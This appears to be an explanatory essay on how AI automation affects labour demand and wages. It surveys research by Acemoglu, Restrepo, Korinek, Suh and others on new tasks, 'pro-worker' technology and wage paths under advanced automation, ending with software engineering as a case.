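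Esposito and Zhang argue that AI's effects should appear within occupations and in the hiring of beginners before they appear in industry totals. The payroll evidence on young workers fits that order, but it does not establish whether AI is creating work as fast as it displaces it, because the payroll gap has other possible causes and there is no equally detailed record of new work.

### Measuring new work against lost work

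To compare the two directly, Esposito and Zhang propose a net reinstatement ratio:

Net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in additional activities ÷ paid hours that automation removes from existing work

If AI removes 100,000 hours of paid work a week and new activities provide 80,000, the ratio of new to displaced hours is 0.8. A ratio above 1 would mean that new work more than replaces the lost hours, but pay could still be worse because the ratio doesn't measure wages.

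They give no figure for AI because nobody can observe the hours that automation removes. Measuring them requires an estimate of how much work people would have done without automation. As a rough substitute, they take the United States between 1990 and 2018 and divide estimated employment in new job titles by the jobs lost in shrinking occupations. The ratio is 1.09 if an occupation counts as shrinking whenever it grew more slowly than total employment, and 2.92 if only absolute losses count.

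Both results are probably too high because they use Lin's method to estimate employment in new titles. Autor and colleagues' direct count was 56 percent as large as that method's estimate. The same correction would reduce 1.09 to about 0.6 and 2.92 to about 1.6, so even the historical record does not show clearly whether new work kept up.

Delays in the statistics would distort the ratio further for AI. In the example above, if half of the 80,000 new hours come from contractors whose work has not yet been counted, the measured ratio is 0.4 instead of 0.8. Payroll data may miss a lot of work. The number of American businesses without employees grew by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. However, most of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not show how many of them AI helped create.

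## When newly created tasks go to people and when they go to machines

A new task raises the demand for labour only if people do it. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume this in their basic model by counting as new tasks only those in which people have the advantage. In their 2018 extension, automation makes such tasks more profitable to invent, which gives a reason to expect a steady supply of them.

### How automation can encourage new tasks

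Inventors can make money by automating existing work or by finding new work for people to do. Suppose a machine could do $100 worth of human work for $70, while a new task would let $90 of human work replace $100 of machine work. Automating saves $30 and the new task saves only $10, so inventors focus on automation. As machines take over more tasks, labour becomes cheaper relative to machines. Once it is 20 percent cheaper, automating saves $10 and the new task saves $28, so inventors switch. The two are equally profitable when labour is about 10.5 percent cheaper than at the start.

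Automation can make new uses of labour more profitable even if pay does not fall because, as Acemoglu and Restrepo explain, it tends to raise productivity by more than it raises wages. They also warn that this effect may be too weak for the creation of new tasks to keep pace with automation.

It fails if machines become cheap enough, as Acemoglu and Restrepo found in *The Race Between Machine and Man* (2016), an earlier version of the research. Suppose the two machine processes in the example above cost $5 and $10 instead of $70 and $100. Labour would then have to become 92 percent cheaper before new tasks were as profitable as automation, and few people could live on wages that low.

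Even when the correction works, it may not restore labour's old position. If better technology permanently cuts the automating machine's cost from $70 to $50, labour must become 21 percent cheaper, rather than 10.5 percent, for the two kinds of invention to balance. The correction can also be slow. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks fell behind displacement in the United States for three decades after 1987, although the falling labour share should have encouraged inventors to create more new tasks.

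### Five kinds of technology

In their 2026 proposal for "pro-worker" AI, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that firms and inventors have poor incentives to create new tasks. They define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five kinds of technology, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Labour share |
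|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Little change |
| Makes existing machines better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Little change |
| Automates tasks | A robot installs the cable | Down | Down |
| Levels expertise | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician read blood oxygen | Up for newcomers, often down for existing experts | Up or down |
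| Creates new tasks | Ethernet, fibre optics, and heating that detects whether a room is occupied | Up | Up |

A better tool can lower pay because higher output also lowers prices. If an electrician installs 25 percent more cable an hour but competition cuts the price of installation by 30 percent, the electrician brings in 12.5 percent less an hour. A robot that installs cable is worse for electricians. Customers may order more installation when the price falls, but robots will do the extra work, and the electrician's skill at installing cable will lose its value in later jobs too.

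Measuring a patient's blood oxygen used to take someone to draw blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. With an oximeter, a medical technician can do it alone, which helps the technician but makes the others' expertise less scarce.

Ethernet and fibre optics, by contrast, required electricians to plan, install and maintain systems that had not existed before. Since no workers already earned a living from that expertise, none lost out when others acquired it. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues call only task-creating technology unambiguously good for workers.

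The claim is too strong if it covers all workers, because a new product can take customers from an old one. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, gives the example of railways taking customers from canal boats. Railways created many new tasks, but canal workers still lost their jobs.

New tasks also vary in how much expertise they need. US statistical agencies did not recognise data scientist as an occupation until 2018, but by 2024 the country had 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehousing and delivery and paid little because almost anyone could learn them. Acemoglu and colleagues consider these jobs closer to an increase in existing kinds of work than to new work.

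Real tools rarely fit one category. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, has built an AI assistant that compares photographs and other information from electricians and engineers with documented faults and suggests repairs. Engineers who use it reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to help workers because it should let them take on harder problems. But writing reports is an existing task, and the assistant may also let less experienced people compete for the same jobs. The researchers have no data on how it has affected pay.

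### Why firms may automate too much

The clearest market failure in the proposal concerns workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker who knows how to make a very profitable product earns $60 an hour but could earn only $40 in another job. A machine that does the work for $50 an hour saves the firm $10. The economy loses $10, because a machine costing $50 frees labour worth only $40 elsewhere. The firm gains only by taking the $20 premium that the worker used to receive from the product's success. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do direct automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium. Managers in conflict with a union have a similar reason to automate, because automation weakens the union's bargaining position.

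Developers also have reasons to favour automation. The leading AI companies know how to build and sell it, and start-ups may follow them if they can profit most by building on those companies' systems and selling them new technology. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026) records another concern from the proposal's launch, that established companies often buy promising start-ups. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the AI industry's ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can, which they think draws research away from tools that depend on human judgement.

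These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they skew investment. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates exist and that their view of where AI investment goes is based on anecdotal evidence. They also accept that tools for creating new tasks may be harder to build or less profitable.

### Gans's objections

The economist Joshua Gans argues that the definition of pro-worker technology contains a paradox, because a technology may not be able to both expand workers' capabilities and raise the value of their expertise. Expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, and a technology that gives more people a capability makes it less scarce.

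Acemoglu and colleagues can answer part of this. They say that expertise must be scarce to pay well. Air traffic controllers, for example, earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, although children's safety depends on the guards. They also put levelling technology in a separate category because it has the effect Gans describes. With a new task, demand for an ability can grow faster than the number of people who have it, so capability and pay rise together. This cannot last indefinitely, because the people who learn the task become its incumbents and the next training tool helps others compete with them. A technology can therefore be good for workers by this definition when it is new and stop being so as its use spreads.

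Gans's second objection is that education also levels expertise. Universal schooling made literacy less scarce and reduced the advantage of people who could already read and write, yet hardly anyone would call schooling bad for workers.

A simple example shows what is at stake. Suppose 100 experts earn $50 an hour and 400 other workers earn $20, for a total of $13,000 an hour. A tool or a training course then lets 100 of the others do the experts' work:

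| Experts' pay afterwards | Pay of the original 100 experts | Pay of the 100 newcomers | Total pay of all 500 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | Down 20% | Up 100% | $14,000 |
| $35 | Down 30% | Up 75% | $13,000 |
| $30 | Down 40% | Up 50% | $12,000 |

The effect depends on how much more expert work customers want at the lower price, so Acemoglu and colleagues are right to call it ambiguous. They also say that a technology can be desirable without being pro-worker, which is probably their best answer about schooling. But that answer makes their definition of pro-worker less useful as a guide to policy. By their account, ride-hailing apps lowered drivers' pay but opened the work to millions of people, who now far outnumber the earlier drivers. A government that cared about workers as a whole might reasonably prefer such an app to a tool that creates a few hundred specialised jobs.

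Acemoglu and colleagues have no good answer to Gans's objection that the effects of AI tools are hard to predict. An AI teaching assistant might let teachers do more sophisticated work or let more people teach. Acemoglu and colleagues also describe an AI helper that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results. They suspect its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers, and they say they cannot forecast which use will prevail.

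Gans also sees no clear link between the market failures and the proposed policies, which include building AI expertise in government and loosening occupational licensing. AEI adds that officials know less than businesses about which technologies will succeed. These objections apply most to attempts to pick particular tools and less to another of the proposals, evening out the tax treatment of labour and equipment, because that requires no forecast about any technology.

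### Horses and tractors

Both the proposal and the self-correcting model assume that inventors can find tasks that suit people better than machines. In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief doubted that they always could. Autor and colleagues quote his prediction that people would become less important in production, just as horses had in farming when tractors first reduced their role and then ended it.

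Machines increased the demand for horses before they replaced them. The reapers that replaced farm labourers after 1850, for example, were horse-drawn. So even if technology has long raised demand for some kind of labour, it may not always do so. The usual reply is that people, unlike horses, can learn new work, which is a good reply as long as there is work left to learn that machines cannot do as cheaply.

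Daniel Susskind argued in 2020 that machines may take over more and more tasks and eventually drive the labour share towards zero. Autor and colleagues accept that this is possible but point out that the share has risen and fallen in the past, and that people do many more kinds of work than they used to.

Past machines, however, usually did one kind of task, and inventors had to design another machine for the next. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) argue that new tasks are new combinations of basic tasks that people already do. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for an AI system, consists of choosing a goal, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before generative AI existed. A machine that could do every basic task could therefore do any new combination of them immediately. Until such a machine exists, a single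 step that machines cannot do may be enough to keep a person in the job.

What matters is how long people keep a new task before machines can do it. In the simplest version of the task model,

Labour share = new tasks per year, as a share of all tasks × years that people keep each one

If 1 percent of tasks are new each year and people do each one for 60 years before machines take it over, the labour share is 60 percent. If people do each task for only 20 years, the share falls to 20 percent, and new tasks would have to arrive three times as fast to keep it at 60 percent. If machines can do new tasks immediately, creating more of them does not raise the labour share.

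### Pay when machines can do nearly everything

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing they require and assume that machines can do every task below a rising threshold. They measure machines in units that can each do as much of an automated task as one worker. People stay scarce, and earn more than a machine, as long as

Share of tasks machines can do < machines ÷ (machines + workers)

With ten machines for every worker, the limit is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Beyond it, so few tasks remain for people alone that some workers have to compete with machines in automated tasks, and nobody earns more than a machine. Applying their formula with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 gives:

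| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

*Ten machines per worker. Output per worker and the wage both equal 1 when machines can do nothing.*

Pay rises at first because machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. It peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks, and most of the gain is lost by the time they can do 90 percent. Rising pay early in automation is therefore weak evidence about pay in later stages.

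More machines would postpone the fall. With 100 per worker instead of ten, the wage at 91 percent would be about 30 instead of 1. Pay therefore depends on a race between automation and investment in machines. Korinek and Suh simulate four versions of it:

- **Steady automation.** Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year but never all of them. Output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year.
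- **Full automation in 20 years.** Wages rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything.
- **Full automation in five years.** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation.** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some remain out of reach. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

The last case shows that pay can fall sharply even if full automation never happens, a point that *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) also makes. In these simulations, wages collapse to about 64 percent below their starting level. The timing is not a forecast, because the chosen values imply that the return on machines eventually reaches 50 percent a year before subtracting wear and tear, and that a fully automated economy grows by 18 percent a year.

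In one extension of the model, AI also automates research, and technical progress can then raise wages again after the collapse. In another, production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and the outlook for wages is worse. If 10 percent of income goes to this fixed input, wages peak after about ten years even under steady automation.

### Scarce computing power

A common reply to these models relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by trading with someone who is worse than you at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a version in which advanced AI compares to people as people compare to ants. Even then, AI might gain by trading with people, because computing power used for one job is not available for another.

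Suppose an hour of a data centre's computing could either handle a batch of enquiries that would take a person ten hours or do research worth $1,000. A firm would rather hire the person to handle the enquiries at any wage below $100 an hour and use the computing for research. But if computing becomes so plentiful that an hour of it is worth only $50 in its next best use, the most a firm would pay the person is $5 an hour. Comparative advantage ensures that people have something useful to do, even if the work pays poorly.

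*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) concludes that, in the long run, a person's wage can be no higher than the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. That value stays above zero because computing always has other uses. But output grows with the supply of computing power while wages do not, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

Computing is still scarce by this standard. Restrepo uses estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers in early 2023, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The supply has grown since and might one day reach 10^54 operations a second, which would make human brainpower negligible. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, describe Restrepo's results as predictions about a world with both AGI and abundant computing. If AGI arrived while computing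 was scarce, many people could keep their jobs for a long time.

Restrepo also concludes, more hopefully, that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they did not, some of them could leave, set up an economy without AGI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages because Restrepo's comparison is with an economy that has no computing power. In the table above, the wage likewise never falls below its level with no automation, yet it falls by nearly four fifths from its peak. Today's workers already benefit from many machines, so their pay could fall a long way without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to total wages, not to each person's, and Restrepo notes that it can fail if people and AI compete for other scarce resources.

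### Essential tasks and human service

People would keep high wages if only they could do something the rest of the economy needed. Restrepo calls such work a bottleneck, and gives energy production, logistics and scientific research as examples. While a bottleneck depends on people, growth elsewhere makes their work more valuable, as in the upper rows of the table. That also makes it the work most worth automating. If AGI can do every task and computing keeps growing, machines will eventually be used in all bottleneck work. People's wages are permanently protected only if some essential tasks stay beyond machines, or if machines learn them slowly enough for investment to keep up.

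Some customers may want a person even when a machine can do the job. Korinek and Suh discuss priests and judges, and find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible. Restrepo is less optimistic. He thinks hospitality and live performance may stay human, but that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best available treatment because a machine provided it.

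The disagreement is mainly about what people are paying for. A patient who wants to get well may accept a machine if it cures more people than doctors do. Somebody who goes to a concert to see a particular singer is paying for that singer's presence, which a machine that reproduced the sound would not provide. Demand for particular people would remain as machines improved, but it would have to be very large to support the pay of everyone who had lost other work.

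A government could also reserve work for people by law. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, slowing automation after the fourteenth year keeps wages growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but it eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have allowed.

### Who writes the code

Programming is a standard example of work that computers created, and people did nearly all of it for more than 70 years. Suppose an AI model writes 90 percent of a software company's code, and total code per engineer grows 20-fold. The engineers would then mostly direct and review the work instead of writing the code themselves.

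This displaces people from a task, though not necessarily from a job. Engineers may even write more code than before. If output has grown 20-fold and people write a tenth of it, they still write twice as much as they used to. With that growth, the amount people write would fall only if the model's share exceeded 95 percent. The quantity of code is also a poor measure of its value, since a long program may do no more than a short one.

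Directing and reviewing are only partly new tasks. Senior programmers have long decided what a program should do and checked their colleagues' code, so an engineer who now spends all day on this is mostly doing more of an old task. Dividing a project among several AI agents, or recognising the mistakes that language models tend to make, is more plausibly new work, because hardly anyone needed that expertise a few years ago. The case therefore involves displacement, new work, and a good deal of existing expert work that AI has made more important.

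Acemoglu and colleagues list coding among the roles that AI will probably automate, and they expect coding skills to lose value as a result. They also argue that AI is generally better suited to working with people than to replacing them, because a tool that replaces someone must be nearly flawless. Programming can combine automation with collaboration because automatic tests catch many errors before anyone uses a program. A model can therefore write most of the code without being flawless, while an engineer remains responsible for the errors that tests miss.

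As with bookkeepers and stock clerks, engineers' pay depends on the hardest work left to them. If they have to find subtle faults in programs that appear to work, their pay may rise while beginners find it harder to enter the field, which would fit the weaker hiring of young developers. If they only have to confirm that a program runs, their pay should fall. How long any gain lasts depends on how soon models can review code as reliably as engineers do.
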